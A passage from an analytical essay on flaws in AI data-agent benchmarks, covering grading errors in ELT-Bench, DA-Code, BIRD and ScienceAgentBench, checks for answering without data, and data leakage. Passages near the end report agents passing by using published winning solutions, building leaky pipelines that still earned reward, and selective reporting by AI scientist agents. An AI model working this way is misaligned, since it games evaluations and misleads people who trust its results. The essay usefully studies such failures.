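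The benchmark looks far worse when mismatches are counted by task rather than by column. At least one mismatched column was the benchmark's fault in 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%). This is consistent with the agent causing two thirds of all mismatches, because a failed task had about eight mismatched columns on average. If each mismatched column independently had a one-in-three chance of being the benchmark's fault, a task with eight would contain at least one such fault 96% of the time (1 − 0.67⁸). The real share is lower, presumably because the faults are concentrated in some of the tasks.

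Of the 67 tasks with a benchmark fault, 55 also contained errors by the agent and deserved to fail anyway. Only 12 failed solely because of the benchmark, so the 82.7% figure overstates the share of failed tasks that the agent had really solved. After the repairs, the number of tasks it passed completely doubled from nine to 18.

### Three disputed columns

One column in a database of countries has the description "The GNP growth rate of the country." The agent used the usual formula, subtracting the old gross national product from the new one and dividing by the old one. For Aruba it got 0.0441, while the reference was 4.41, the same quantity as a percentage. The agent's values differed from the reference by exactly this factor of 100 for all 178 countries with a value, so the column had a match rate of 0%, the same as it would have had if the agent had used the wrong formula.

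*ELT-Bench-Verified* calls the agent's version arguably more faithful to the instruction, since a rate is mathematically a ratio. That seems too generous, because economists routinely quote growth rates in percent, and someone who finds 0.0441 on a dashboard of percentages will think the economy barely grew. But the description allows both versions, and the agent plainly knew how to compute growth, so the failure is evidence about its formatting rather than its analysis.

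A column in a football database is defined as the number of matches each team won in "the 2010 season". Football seasons in much of Europe run from one summer to the next, so this could mean 2009/10 or 2010/11, or the calendar year. The agent chose 2009/10 and gave Lech Poznań 19 wins, while the reference has 15. Only about 40% of teams matched the reference. When the auditors' model tried 2010/11, every team matched. The agent's query was competent, but it used a different valid reading of the instruction from the reference.

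The auditors left this fault in the benchmark, as they did with all 32 ambiguous columns, because they consider handling unclear requests part of the agent's job. They repaired the growth rate, although the two cases are similar. In both, the instruction permits several answers and the script accepts only one. The auditors acknowledge that reasonable annotators might classify columns differently. Annotators who classed the growth rate as ambiguous would leave that column as a failure, and the repaired score might then be lower.

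The third example comes from a question-and-answer site for programmers. A column should contain 1 if "the most influential user" wrote the post and 0 otherwise. The auditors tried five definitions of the most influential user, such as the one with the highest reputation, the most posts or the most upvotes. None reproduced the reference, which assigns 1 to 56 posts by two users who each have a reputation of 995 and rank around 306th on the site. It assigns 0 to posts by users with reputations of 87,393 and 65,272.

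The model found a rule that matched every row, "reputation equals 995", but nobody could have inferred it from the instructions, so a perfect match doesn't show whether a reference is right. Partial matches are just as uninformative. The five sensible definitions agreed with the reference on 98.07% to 99.74% of the 91,966 posts, but a column of all zeros would have agreed on 99.94%, because only 56 posts have a 1.

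### Engineers asked to write the right answer

To replace the wrong reference values, Claude Opus 4.5 had proposed a corrected query for each of the 30 columns in this group, which were spread over 24 tasks. Before using these queries, the auditors asked three data engineers to write their own for all 30 columns. The engineers had the instructions and the source data but did not see the old reference or the model's proposals. The comparison ignored format differences so that any disagreements would be substantive.

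Pairs of engineers got the same result for 46.7% to 70.0% of the columns, or 57.8% on average. All three engineers got different results on six columns. At least two agreed on each of the other 24, and their shared result matched the model's proposal on ten. On average, an engineer agreed with the model on only 36.7% of the columns. The auditors concluded that any new reference would be arbitrary and removed the 30 columns. Every affected data model kept its other columns, so the number of data models remained 203.

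Removal was the right decision, since agents shouldn't be graded against an answer on which competent people disagree this often. But the result also casts some doubt on the label "wrong reference values". If engineers with full access to the data read a description in three ways, the description is underspecified, even if the stored answer is also wrong. The published comparison covers the engineers' results and the model's proposals, but not the original reference values. Including them would have shown how many of the 30 at least one engineer could reproduce.

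The 57.8% figure applies to the 30 worst columns out of 2,494, which the auditors selected because no sensible query fitted the reference. Engineers would surely agree more often on the rest. The result is still a reason for caution about the model's part in the audit. Its reports may be reliable when a query matches the reference exactly, but when there was no match to confirm its interpretation, its proposals agreed with the engineers less often than the engineers agreed with one another.

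### What the repairs changed

The auditors regraded SWE-Agent's output with each repair alone and then with both. They also graded a second agent, which used the same model in a simpler scaffold based on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The table shows how many of the 203 data models passed.

| Version of the benchmark | SWE-Agent | ReAct agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
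| Original | 46 (22.66%) | 41 (20.20%) |
| Repaired script only | 61 (30.05%) | – |
| 30 columns removed only | 50 (24.63%) | – |
| Both repairs | 66 (32.51%) | 66 (32.51%) |

Most of the gain came from the script, where accepting equivalent output added 15 data models. Removing the disputed columns added four. Together the two repairs added 20, so at least one data model needed both.

These numbers give a rough value for β, the share of correct work that a grader fails. If the repaired verdicts are right, SWE-Agent built 66 data models correctly and the original benchmark failed 20 of them, so β was about 0.30. For the ReAct agent, it failed 25 of 66, so β was about 0.38. Both agents used the same language model, but the original benchmark failed five more of the ReAct agent's correct data models, which gave SWE-Agent a lead that disappeared after the repairs. This suggests that grading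 two agents with the same strict script can still produce a wrong comparison.

The ReAct agent's results are some evidence that the repairs weren't just fitted to SWE-Agent. The auditors derived every repair from SWE-Agent's failures, yet the ReAct agent gained more from them. The two agents also passed somewhat different sets of data models. But both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may share many habits of formatting and interpretation. A model from another company might have exposed other faults.

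The auditors also checked the new script against human judgement. Three engineers reviewed 20 of the 156 columns that the old script had rejected and the new one accepted, without knowing what either script had decided. By majority vote, they judged the agent's values equivalent to the reference in all 20. This is good support for the repair, but such a small sample does not rule out errors in up to about 14% of the 156 columns.

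A more lenient script can also create new false passes. If it ignores a factor of 100, it may accept 0.0441 from an agent that was explicitly told to report a percentage. The auditors also count writing 0 for a missing value as a matter of representation when the instructions don't specify what to do. This is often harmless, but it can change a result. If two shops sold 100 and 200 units and a third shop's figure is missing, the average of the two known figures is 150, but counting the missing one as 0 lowers it to 100.

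The benchmark has continued to change since the audit. *ELT-Bench Inputs*, the public release of its data, now contains a fifth version of the reference answers, with 202 tables instead of the earlier 203 data models. An ELT-Bench score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the version used.

### An audit that could only raise the score

The auditors excluded every matching column from their main analysis. Their two repairs, a more lenient script and fewer columns, could turn a failure into a pass but were not designed to do the reverse. The score could therefore only stay the same or rise, even if some of the work that had passed contained errors. The 20 additional passes may still be correct, but 32.51% is not a fully corrected score, because the audit provides a good estimate of false failures and almost none of false passes.

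In one small check of passes, the engineers who judged the 20 changed columns also looked at 15 columns that both scripts had accepted, as part of the same study, and found no errors. If 18% of all accepted columns were wrong, a random sample of 15 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the check therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to about 18% among passes.

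The uncertainty is larger still for α, the share of incorrect work that the script accepts. Both scripts accepted 1,572 columns, and 18% of these is about 285. Both rejected 474, not counting the 30 with disputed references. If all 474 were wrong and 285 wrong columns had passed, the script would have accepted more than a third of all wrong columns. Nothing suggests that α was this high, but the check can't exclude it.

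The engineers also saw the column's description, the reference values and the agent's values, and judged only whether the two sets of values were equivalent. This check can reveal a script that treats different values as the same. It is unlikely to reveal that an agent reached the right values through a faulty query, or made a mistake that happened to match one in the reference.

The study included another 15 columns that both scripts had rejected, which could have shown how many false failures remained after the repairs. However, the published figures for these columns contradict each other. *ELT-Bench-Verified* reports that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15, but also that the engineers judged only seven equivalent to the reference. Since both scripts rejected all 15, they must have agreed with the engineers on the other eight. These columns therefore can't be used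 as evidence in either direction.

The overall counts are also inconsistent. The study of the script reports that the new script rejected 474 of SWE-Agent's 2,202 columns, while the comparison of the two agents reports 348 out of the same total. The difference of 126 may be a counting error. But if the final script accepted 126 columns that the auditors had not classified as false failures, some of the 66 passes would be undeserved.

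The loading score has received even less scrutiny. *ELT-Bench-Verified* calls this stage largely solved for the sources and tools that the benchmark covers, based on the 96% success rate. The test behind that rate only counts rows. It catches duplicate loads, such as when an agent in the original experiments triggered the same job three times and ended up with 300 rows instead of 100. A load that garbled a column but kept every row would pass, and the error would be noticed only if a later data model used that column.

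Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, shows how many faulty pipelines can pass a test of the finished tables. He had 11 models write pipelines for 40 tasks and tested each pipeline once on a fixed set of data, as ELT-Bench does. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% passed. He then ran the same pipelines again with the same records arriving late, twice or out of order, as often happens in real systems. Of the pipelines that had passed the first test, between 7.0% and 79.2% now produced a wrong table without an error message. One pipeline checked each new sale against the stored history but not against other sales in the same batch. When a sale arrived twice in one batch, the pipeline counted both copies and reported revenue of 675 instead of 425.

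Kothari designed his tasks to provoke such errors, so his rates can't be applied to ELT-Bench. ELT-Bench also doesn't require a pipeline to survive repeated deliveries, so an agent only has to build the right table once. The finding matters to someone who wants to use the score as evidence that an agent can build pipelines for daily use. An auditor who looked only at rejected tables would have missed these errors, because the tables were correct when the script checked them.

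## Faulty instructions and reference answers

DA-Code, like ELT-Bench, has failed correct work. One of its tasks asks for summary statistics on a set of purchases, broken down by device and gender, in a file that matches a supplied template. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's output for this task next to the reference. For women with Android devices, the agent gave a mean price of 400.75, while the reference has 400.7475035663338. The output failed even though all of its figures are correct to two decimals, which is a normal way to report prices, and the instruction doesn't mention precision.

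The published account covers only the rounding, but the task has a second fault. The instruction asks for the total purchases, the average purchase amount and the number of purchases in each group. The reference file contains the mean, the median and the standard deviation, so only the average appears in both. The agent delivered the same columns as the reference, presumably because it copied them from the template. An agent that computed the three statistics in the instruction would have failed however it rounded them.

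The agent's work would have passed with a small numerical tolerance, but Huang and colleagues describe none for tables. DA-Code's Appendix C, which explains the grading in more detail, covers only charts and machine learning. Huang and colleagues also write that task instructions clearly specify the expected format, but the instructions for this task do not.

### What a filter on failures can show

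Pisupati and colleagues found the example while building a dataset on how well language models criticise agents' work. They used only the 152 tasks in two of DA-Code's categories, data manipulation and data insights, which looked the most reliable and consistent when they inspected the benchmark. Because some of these tasks were underspecified, the researchers ran two models, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all of them and discarded every task on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, which left 50 tasks.

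The other 102 tasks were not necessarily faulty, because the filter removes any task that the models usually fail, whatever the reason. Suppose the models fail 70% of attempts at one task because they choose the wrong join, and 70% of attempts at another because they round. The first task is hard and the second is faulty, but the filter discards both. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the filter favours easier tasks, but they accepted this because false failures could have misled the people annotating their dataset.

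The filter can also keep a faulty task. An agent that writes out every decimal will pass the purchase task, so if the two models usually did that, the filter would keep the task with both of its faults. Success rates alone can't distinguish a difficult task from a faulty one, so someone has to compare the instruction with the reference solution and the grading script.

### Cross-checking the parts of a task

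*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced BenchGuard, a tool that uses a language model to make this comparison. It sorts faults into four categories by the part of the task that needs fixing. The table shows how many faults of each kind were found in two scientific benchmarks. An audit with BenchGuard found the faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's designers confirmed all of them. Human experts who revised tasks in BIXBench, a collection of 205 bioinformatics questions, identified the faults in that benchmark.

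| Part at fault | Typical faults | ScienceAgentBench | BIXBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data or wrong output format | 4 | 3 |
| Grading script | A check that doesn't fit the instruction, or an unsuitable tolerance | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction | Missing, contradictory or impossible requirements | 7 | 21 |
| Environment | Missing software, wrong file paths or too few resources | 0 | 0 |

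The model receives all four parts of a task in one prompt and checks them in a fixed order. It first identifies the output the instruction asks for. Then it traces the reference program line by line to see whether it uses the right files, columns and method, and does the same for the grading script. Next it looks for information missing from the instruction. It must report only choices that nobody could discover, such as a significance threshold, and ignore anything an agent could find by opening the files, such as a column name. After checking the environment, it merges findings that a single repair would resolve. Each finding in the final report cites the relevant lines of code, and a person decides whether it is a real fault.

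In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction named the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference program read bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. Tu and colleagues suggest changing the instruction to name the file packaged with the task, so ecg_1000hz.csv was apparently never supplied. A careful agent that stopped and reported the missing file would fail, while one that silently switched to another file might pass, although most employers would want to know about the switch.

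Another task asked for a ranked list of drugs with one SMILES string per line. SMILES is a text code for molecules, in which the antiviral drug foscarnet can be written as C(=O)(O)P(=O)(O)O. The grading script searched the lines for the word "Foscarnet", so a list in the requested format would fail however good its ranking was. An agent could pass only by disregarding the instruction and writing the drug names.

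The 12 confirmed faults affect about one in eight of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks. One is a confusion between Pearson's *r*, which measures correlation, and *R*², which measures how much variation a model explains. In a simple linear regression, *R*² is the square of *r*, so a correct *r* of 0.8 would look like a serious error if the reference answer were 0.64.

The division into categories is less firm than the table suggests, because when two parts of a task contradict each other, either can be changed to fit the other. BenchGuard prompts the model to blame the instruction whenever a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ScienceAgentBench team repaired the 12 tasks. For four of them, the team changed a different part from the one BenchGuard's developers had blamed. In the SMILES task, for instance,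 it left the script's search for names alone and rewrote the instruction to specify names.

The high number of instruction faults in BIXBench is better supported. For 17 of the 24 issues, the experts changed only the question, not the stored answer.

### What the recall figures leave out

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard with five language models. On ScienceAgentBench, the models together identified 11 of the 12 confirmed faults exactly. But the list of 12 came from auditing the benchmark with BenchGuard, so the result shows that the models can find these faults again but doesn't measure how many others the method misses.

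BIXBench provides a fairer test of BenchGuard, because experts had reviewed 50 BIXBench tasks and revised 17 independently of the tool. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues, and the five models together matched 20 (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13, and at least three models agreed on only 11. Phylo, the company that released the revised tasks, also employs some of BenchGuard's developers, though the developers state that the experts' revisions were independent of the tool.

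The match rate also depends on which language model judges the matches. One model compared each finding with each expert issue, which gave a total of 20. When two other models repeated the comparison, the totals were 19 and 17. The researchers checked by hand all the exact matches behind the total of 20 and found none that were wrong.

Even a perfect match rate would not show that BenchGuard finds every fault, because the experts' list is incomplete. In one task, the reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not corrected it. The experts also made one arguably unnecessary revision, telling agents to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

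Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, counting repeats, and 272 of them did not match an expert issue. Tu and colleagues judged that 24 of these 272 pointed to real contradictions, covering five distinct problems, none yet confirmed by the benchmark's designers. Most of the rest were general complaints about the grading, disputes over defensible methods or requests for information that agents already had. Sorting the findings took less than an hour and the model calls cost less than $15, so the false alarms are a small nuisance for someone repairing a benchmark, but they make the number of findings an unreliable estimate of the number of faults.

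### An audit of database questions

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test a narrower skill than DA-Code does. The system writes a database query to answer a question, and the grader compares the query's result with that of a reference query. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two of these benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD, from which ELT-Bench took most of its databases, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). The Spider 2.0-Snow figure is for the queries as of August 2025, before the benchmark's designers updated them in October.

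An AI agent first examined every question by running test queries on the database. Two of the four researchers then judged each flagged question separately, and all four discussed any disagreement. In BIRD, they upheld 228 of 274 flags. They added the errors from an earlier audit and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in the same databases.

For more than half of the faulty questions in each benchmark, the reference query was based on a misunderstanding of the data. In a student club's database, for example, one event can have several rows in the budget table, but some reference queries for an event's budget don't add them up. Other errors came from a lack of background knowledge. The reference query for one question about pupils in grades 1 to 12 uses K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. About 30% of the faulty BIRD questions were ambiguous.

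These rates count every question with a flaw, including an unclear output format, so they do not measure the share of answers graded incorrectly. For example, a query that mistakenly counts kindergarten pupils may still identify the largest school correctly. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 flawed ones, and ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

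After the corrections, twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62 correct answers to 81 (a relative change of +31%), and SFT CodeS-15B lost the most, falling from 56 to 52 (−7%). For each system, the corrections turned an average of 16.4 failures into passes and 8.0 passes into failures. About a quarter of the verdicts therefore changed, which is more than the changes in total scores suggest, because the new failures offset some of the new passes.

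The ranking changed a great deal. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, and the former leader fell to seventh. GSR dropped from fourth to 13th even though its score rose by 3%, because other systems gained more. The old and new rankings had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The old ranking on the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the change.

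Not all of the improvement comes from correcting false failures, because Jin and colleagues ran the systems again, in many cases on reworded questions. CHESS passed 26 corrected questions that it had previously failed. For 12 of them, only the reference query had changed, and 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries matched the new reference, so those 11 were clearly false failures. Several arose because the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which makes a count ignore duplicates. Without DISTINCT, a count of customers in a table listing three orders from two customers gives three instead of two.

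In the other 14 cases, the question or the background information had also changed. CHESS may have been right under a different reading of the old question, or it may have answered correctly only once the question was clear. The second possibility is still a reason to doubt that the old score measured query writing, but it doesn't show that the old answer was correct.

The losses show how a wrong reference can also produce false passes. SFT CodeS-15B had left out DISTINCT in two places where the annotators had also omitted it, so it matched the wrong reference and lost those points after the correction. In another question, about the slowest lap in a race, the reference query sorted times stored as text, which ranks an 11-minute lap below a two-minute one. No lap in the original data was long enough to expose the mistake, but Jin and colleagues added one that was.

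### Why repair had a smaller effect on ScienceAgentBench

ScienceAgentBench-Verified, the repaired version of the scientific benchmark, has nine revised instructions and three tasks with corrected reference programs or results. According to Moussa and colleagues, the revision usually changed the number of tasks an agent solved by one or two.

| Agent | Original | Verified | Change in solved tasks |
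| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 45.1% | +1 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 | 43.1% | 45.1% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, correcting its own errors | 35.3% | 38.2% | +3 |

Part of the contrast with BIRD comes from the units. A relative change looks large when the starting score is low. The small model Qwen3-8B went from 6.5% to 8.2% on ScienceAgentBench, which is a relative gain of 26% but a difference of less than two tasks. In percentage points, the changes on BIRD ranged from −4 to +19.

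Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the number of repairs. Jin and colleagues corrected 48% of their questions, while the ScienceAgentBench team corrected 12% of its tasks. On BIRD, the average system had a net gain of 8.4 answers from 48 corrections, or about 0.18 per correction. The three agents in the table gained an average of two tasks from 12 corrections, or about 0.17 per correction. This close agreement is partly luck, given how few agents and repairs there are, but it suggests that a typical repair had about the same effect on both benchmarks.

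ScienceAgentBench may have fewer faults, or its auditors may have found a smaller share of them. The audits also used different standards. The 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench include only those that BenchGuard flagged and the designers accepted, while the BIRD audit counted any reasonable ambiguity and searched for repeats of known mistakes. BIXBench, with 17 of 50 tasks revised, falls between the two. These percentages are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the benchmarks by quality.

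The effect of a faulty reference answer depends partly on how the benchmark grades. BIRD requires the agent's query to return the same result as the reference query, so a reference that is off by one duplicate row can cause a correct answer to fail. Many ScienceAgentBench tests only require an output to reach a threshold, so a small flaw in the reference solution often doesn't change the verdict.

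A small average effect can still change how agents rank when their scores are close. Claude Code solved one more task than Codex CLI on the original ScienceAgentBench, but the two tied after the revision. The repairs to ELT-Bench also erased a lead. A one-task lead is not good evidence that one agent is better, but leaderboards routinely rank agents by such margins.

Some results on ScienceAgentBench fell after the repair. One version of Qwen3-8B, trained on solutions from a larger model, went from 14.7% to 13.7% with three attempts at each task, a loss of one task. Tu and colleagues cite a different decline, from 43.1% to 41.2%, as a sign that the old benchmark had given too much credit. This is doubtful because the figure measures how many tasks had a program that ran and saved its output in the right place, not how many were solved. Changes to file names and output paths could lower it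 even if the old benchmark had never passed a wrong solution.

### Choices that authors take for granted

Tu and colleagues attribute many of these faults to two psychological effects. Solution fixation is designers' tendency to stay attached to a solution they have already seen. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. A scientist who has written a working analysis knows which samples to drop and which variables to control for. These choices then seem too obvious to mention in the instruction, even though the reference answer depends on them.

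BIXBench has several faults of this kind. One question asks for the genes whose activity differs between patients with a disease and a control group, but the reference program also adjusts for sex, which the question doesn't mention. Another asks for the correlation between gene length and average expression, but the reference program first removes some genes with a filter that the question doesn't mention. Both steps may be good practice, but an agent that skips them has still done what the question asked, and it will get a different number.

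The way designers produce tasks probably makes this worse. For example, DA-Code's annotators deliberately cut explicit steps from their instructions, but an agent can't work out some decisions from the data, such as whether the owner of a purchase table wants two decimal places or thirteen.

If the only problem were that authors can't see their own assumptions, the other people who checked these tasks should have caught the errors. ScienceAgentBench went through several rounds of review involving nine subject experts. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second, which would normally suggest that few errors were left.

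A reviewer who reads the instruction together with the reference solution learns the author's choices within minutes, so the instruction seems complete even when it has a gap. Someone solving the task from the instruction alone will notice the gap, or at least produce a different answer. When three engineers did this for the worst columns in ELT-Bench, they often disagreed with one another. Tu and colleagues offer their explanation as an interpretation and don't test it. A study could test it by giving the same tasks to reviewers with and without the reference solution and comparing how many gaps each group reports.

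The explanation also covers only some of the faults. A hidden adjustment for sex is an unstated choice, but counting kindergarten pupils in grades 1 to 12 is a mistake. Mistakes about the data were the most common kind in BIRD. Independent annotators can make the same mistake if they rely on the same documentation. BIRD's description of its schools database labelled one column "unuseful", although it distinguishes schools from school districts. At least five reference queries about schools left that column out. A second annotator who trusted the label would have written the same wrong query.

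## Passing without sound analysis

SFT CodeS-15B gained points on BIRD by making the same mistake as the annotators. An agent can also match the reference answer or do well on a hidden test without analysing the data soundly, even if the task, the reference and the grading script have no faults.

### Answering without the files

A simple way to find out whether a task requires its data is to withhold the data. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the data files from three benchmarks. The models' average accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, which tests statistical and causal reasoning about tables, by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, which tests data-driven discovery, and by 86.8% on DAEval, a set of short analysis questions.

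These are most naturally read as relative drops, although Nie and colleagues don't specify. Leading models answer about 60% of the questions correctly on a cleaned version of QRData, so a relative drop of 40.5% leaves them at about 36%. That means they kept roughly three fifths of their accuracy without seeing any rows of the data. They kept 56% of their accuracy on DiscoveryBench and 13% on DAEval. If the figures were percentage points instead, a model at 60% on QRData would fall to 19.5%, still about a third of its normal score.

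The blind runs show that a model could have passed without the data, but not that it did so in its normal runs, where it may well have computed the answer from the files. Passing a question that models can answer blind is therefore weak evidence of analysis, but it isn't evidence of cheating. The DAEval result also shows that short answers don't necessarily cause the problem. For example, one DAEval question requires a p-value to four decimal places, which is very hard to guess.

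For their own collection, Nie and colleagues gave each question to five leading models without the files and removed it if at least three answered correctly. This filter lowered the QRData score of every model they tested, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and small open-weight models lost the most. The filter also removes questions that are easy with the data, so the drop doesn't directly measure how much shortcuts had inflated the scores. For example, in a set of 100 questions, an agent with the files might correctly answer 27 of the 30 that the filter removes and 35 of the 70 that it keeps. Filtering would then lower the agent's score from 62% to 50%, a relative drop of 19%, even if it had worked out all 27 answers from the data.

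### Memory, guesses and prior knowledge

A model that answers correctly without the data may be remembering the answer. The answers to some of the bioinformatics tasks that Nie and colleagues added to their collection are findings from published papers, which a model may have read in training. Remembering those findings doesn't help a model analyze a folder of new sales records, so a benchmark that rewards such recall overstates the model's competence at that work.

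Guessing is a separate problem, and the three-of-five filter handles it poorly. Some QRData questions offer three options: the first thing causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. If five models guess independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10(1/3)³(2/3)² + 5(1/3)⁴(2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 51/243 ≈ 0.21

The filter would therefore remove about a fifth of these questions, and a guesser would still have a one-in-three chance on each of the rest. One of the new bioinformatics questions offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as answers, so an agent guessing at random would pass it a quarter of the time. Asking for the number itself would mostly solve this.

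Whether using prior knowledge counts as a shortcut is harder to judge. A doctor asked whether one kind of pain causes another has an opinion before seeing the data, and that opinion is part of a medical analyst's skill. Prior knowledge also helps an analyst notice that a column must be wrong. The filter treats it as a shortcut, which makes sense for a test of data analysis, because analysis matters most when the data contradict what people expect. An agent that assumes a price rise reduced sales will be right about most companies, but it will miss the one where sales went up. If every reference answer agrees with common sense, the benchmark can't show whether an agent checked the data.

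### Using other people's solutions

An agent with web access doesn't need to have memorised a solution. MLE-bench uses past Kaggle competitions, and many winners have published their code and described their methods. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that searches the web during a task can find the winning write-ups for that same competition. Other systems use knowledge bases compiled from competition websites, and their developers often don't report whether the test competitions were left out. A hidden test set doesn't stop an agent from scoring well this way, because a winning method also works on the hidden rows.

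Some developers exclude the test competitions by name, but this can miss solutions posted under related competitions. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first one's winning solution. An agent tested on the first could therefore find much of the solution in a notebook for the second.

The best system on MLE-bench earned medals in 17% of competitions in late 2024 and in over 60% in early 2026. The benchmark's leaderboard has since stopped accepting new entries, partly because of concerns about these sources. No one knows how much of the rise came from published solutions, and an agent that could have found a solution may not have used it.

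Experience from other competitions can also greatly improve results without revealing the answer. Jin and colleagues had one agent extract lessons from 148 competitions and gave them to a second agent for 12 test competitions. None of the 148 could have been influenced by a test competition, as a later edition of it might be. The lessons raised the second agent's normalised score on all 12 tasks, by an average of 123.9%. In an energy forecasting task, every run with the lessons beat the best run without them, although none of the related competitions concerned energy.

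Human competitors read about earlier competitions, so it would be odd to forbid agents from doing the same. A sensible rule would allow information that someone could have known before the competition and exclude anything that came out of it. A score obtained with the winning write-up at hand is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a new problem, which has no such write-up.

### Replacing the data with noise

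Withholding the files works for questions with a known answer. For open questions, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, kept the files but shuffled each column independently. This preserves every value but breaks any relation between columns, so an agent that still reports the relation must be getting it from somewhere other than the data.

The researchers used 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked GPT-5.2-Codex to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They varied the input in five ways that shouldn't change a careful analyst's conclusion, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with generic ones, and opening the question with a strong opinion for or against. They ran each variation 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, which gave 100 answers on each for every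 dataset.

They then applied two checks. The first tests whether the average answer on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. The second measures the overlap between the two sets of answers:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f* and *g* are the smoothed distributions of the answers on real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the agent never gives similar answers to both and 1 if the distributions are identical. For example, if all answers on shuffled data are below 60 and 80% of those on real data are above 60, the overlap can't exceed 0.2, the limit the researchers chose for passing.

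Five datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues summarise the other six as cases in which a positive conclusion is not well supported, but in five of those the agent's average answer was no, so it mostly didn't draw a positive conclusion. A high overlap is also unsurprising in those five, since no is the right answer for shuffled data too. The sixth dataset, on Californian schools, was the only one where the agent's average answer was yes and was hard to tell from its answers to shuffled data, with an average of 55.8 and an overlap of 0.28.

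The checks did respond to real signal in a simulation. The researchers replaced the outcomes with artificial ones for which the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. At 10%, the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. As the signal grew, the agent's answers became more positive on nine datasets. On the other two, the question was about an effect in the opposite direction, so more negative answers were correct.

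These results are fairly reassuring about the risk of an agent finding patterns in noise, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of its analysis. Suppose an agent relies on a column that reveals the outcome. Shuffling destroys that column's relation to the outcome too, so the agent will answer differently on real and shuffled data and pass both checks, even though its method is unsound.

### Data leakage

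Data leakage occurs when someone builds or checks a predictive model with information that won't be available when the model makes real predictions. Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will leave. In a file of 100 past customers, 20 have left, and a column called "final invoice date" has an entry for exactly those 20. A model that uses only this column is right about all 100, and about every customer in a test file with the same column. But current customers have no final invoice, so in real use the model predicts that everyone will stay and misses everyone who leaves.

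In that case the leak is in a column, but it can also come from how an analyst divides the data. When one outcome is rare, analysts often create artificial examples of it by blending similar real cases. If they do this before setting aside rows for validation, some artificial training cases will be blends of validation cases, so the model is trained partly on information from the rows used to validate it. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes this mistake in work on births and credit-card fraud. It also cites a catalogue by Kapoor and Narayanan of 294 papers with documented leakage in 17 fields. Human scientists often make these mistakes too, so an agent that makes them isn't necessarily worse than the people who would otherwise do the work.

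Some kinds of leak also inflate scores more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds on eight datasets with three types of model, keeping the data, the split and the metric fixed. The kinds that used the outcomes themselves or reused held-out rows inflated scores the most. Calculating an average over all rows to rescale a column or fill gaps is also a leak, but not one of these. The number of leaks in an agent's code is therefore a poor guide to how wrong its result is.

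Such errors can be elaborate. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a paper on classifying electrical signals. The agent generated its own data by giving each class a characteristic curve and adding noise. It then fitted the same type of curve to each noisy signal, which recovered the values that defined the class, and passed these values to the classifier. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain in the paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation. But the fitted values had nearly identified the correct class before the classifier did any work. The agent still received a reward of 0.63.

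That is a single case, but Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, found leakage, misuse of metrics and selective reporting in two open-source systems for automated research. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that tests for crashes rarely detect errors such as a wrongly chosen control variable. It also reports that up to 27% of the failures on the benchmark DSEval came from code that silently altered the data or other variables, even when the final output was correct. A script that compares only the answers would pass such code.

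### When the score rewards the leak

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose the inputs for a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. A hospital needs this prediction soon after the patient arrives, but the data also include the length of the stay, the procedures carried out and the complications that arose later.

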